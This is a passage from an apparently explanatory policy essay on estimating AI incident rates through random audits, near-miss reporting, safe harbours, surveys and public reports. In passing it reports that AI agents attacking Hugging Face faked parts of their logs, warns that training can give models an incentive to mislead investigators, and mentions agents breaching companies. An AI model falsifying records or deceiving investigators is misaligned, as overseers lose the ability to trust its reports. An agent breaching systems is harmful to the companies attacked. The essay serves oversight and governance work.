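The made-up pharmacy chatbot from the first section had 50 million conversations a year, of which 10,000 led to harm. A random sample of 100,000 conversations should contain about 20 of the harmful ones. If it contained 20 and the auditor recognised them all, the estimated total would be 10,000, with a 95 per cent range of about 6,100 to 15,400. The sample would probably include none of the 100 severe incidents, because the expected number is 0.2. Compulsory reports therefore work best for rare, severe incidents, while random audits are better suited to common, minor ones.

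Reading 100,000 conversations is expensive, so an AI model would have to do most of it, and its false alarms could easily outnumber the 20 real cases. Reading customers' medical questions also raises privacy problems. The logs contain the chatbot's bad advice but often no mention of the stomach ache that followed, so somebody would have to contact a sample of customers to find out how many were harmed.

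The auditor also needs access that the company doesn't control. OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the breach to 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and specifying what data developers must keep. These measures would make audits easier, though GovAI does not propose random sampling in its summary.

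Some logs can't be trusted or don't exist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their policy memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, warn that the way developers train some models gives those models an incentive to mislead investigators. They also point out that developers can't easily observe what goes wrong with a model after releasing it for anyone to download. They want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build products on such models.

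### Near misses and protection from liability

GovAI also recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once.

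Near misses are useful for finding weaknesses but a poor basis for a rate. Companies can disagree about which risks were foreseeable, and a company that trains its staff to notice close calls will report more of them. A near-miss scheme would also produce far more reports to read than a scheme limited to serious harm.

Companies also object to the legal risk. A candid report may describe what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, and Hoefer points out that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and honestly. The task force moved in this direction in November, when it urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

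Critics could reasonably object that a safe harbour lets careless companies escape the consequences of the harm they cause. A temporary safe harbour would also distort the trend in reported incidents, because companies might report more only while the protection lasted.

### Surveys and reports from outsiders

Prevalence surveys can cover products whose makers keep no logs or refuse to share them. They suffer from forgetting, as contact diaries do, and their other main weakness is false positives. If one adult in 1,000 has suffered a certain harm in the past year, a survey of 10,000 adults should include ten who have. If only 0.5 per cent of the others wrongly say they have suffered it, they add 50 false cases, and the estimate is six times too high. Interviewers can reduce the error by asking for details, at extra cost.

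Outsiders can also report incidents without waiting for a survey, because SB 53 requires California to accept reports from the public. The state's emergency office must review developers' reports, but it is only permitted, not required, to review the public's. Public reports deserve more attention. According to GovAI, people learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had breached, and the developers' own announcements, not from mandatory reports. The brief also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its source, which would have helped the officials who received Claude's visa applications.

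Public reports have the same biases as posts on social media, and a competitor or short seller might exaggerate an incident. Matias and Zhang recommend making reporting easier and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards. They also warn that reports will be unreliable until there are agreed standards for their contents.

Even biased outside reports would let a regulator test whether companies obey the law. If outsiders found 20 incidents above the threshold and companies had already reported 15 of them, the estimated compliance rate would be about 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 51 to 91 per cent. That estimate would probably be too high, because companies have more reason to report an incident when they expect somebody else to discover it.
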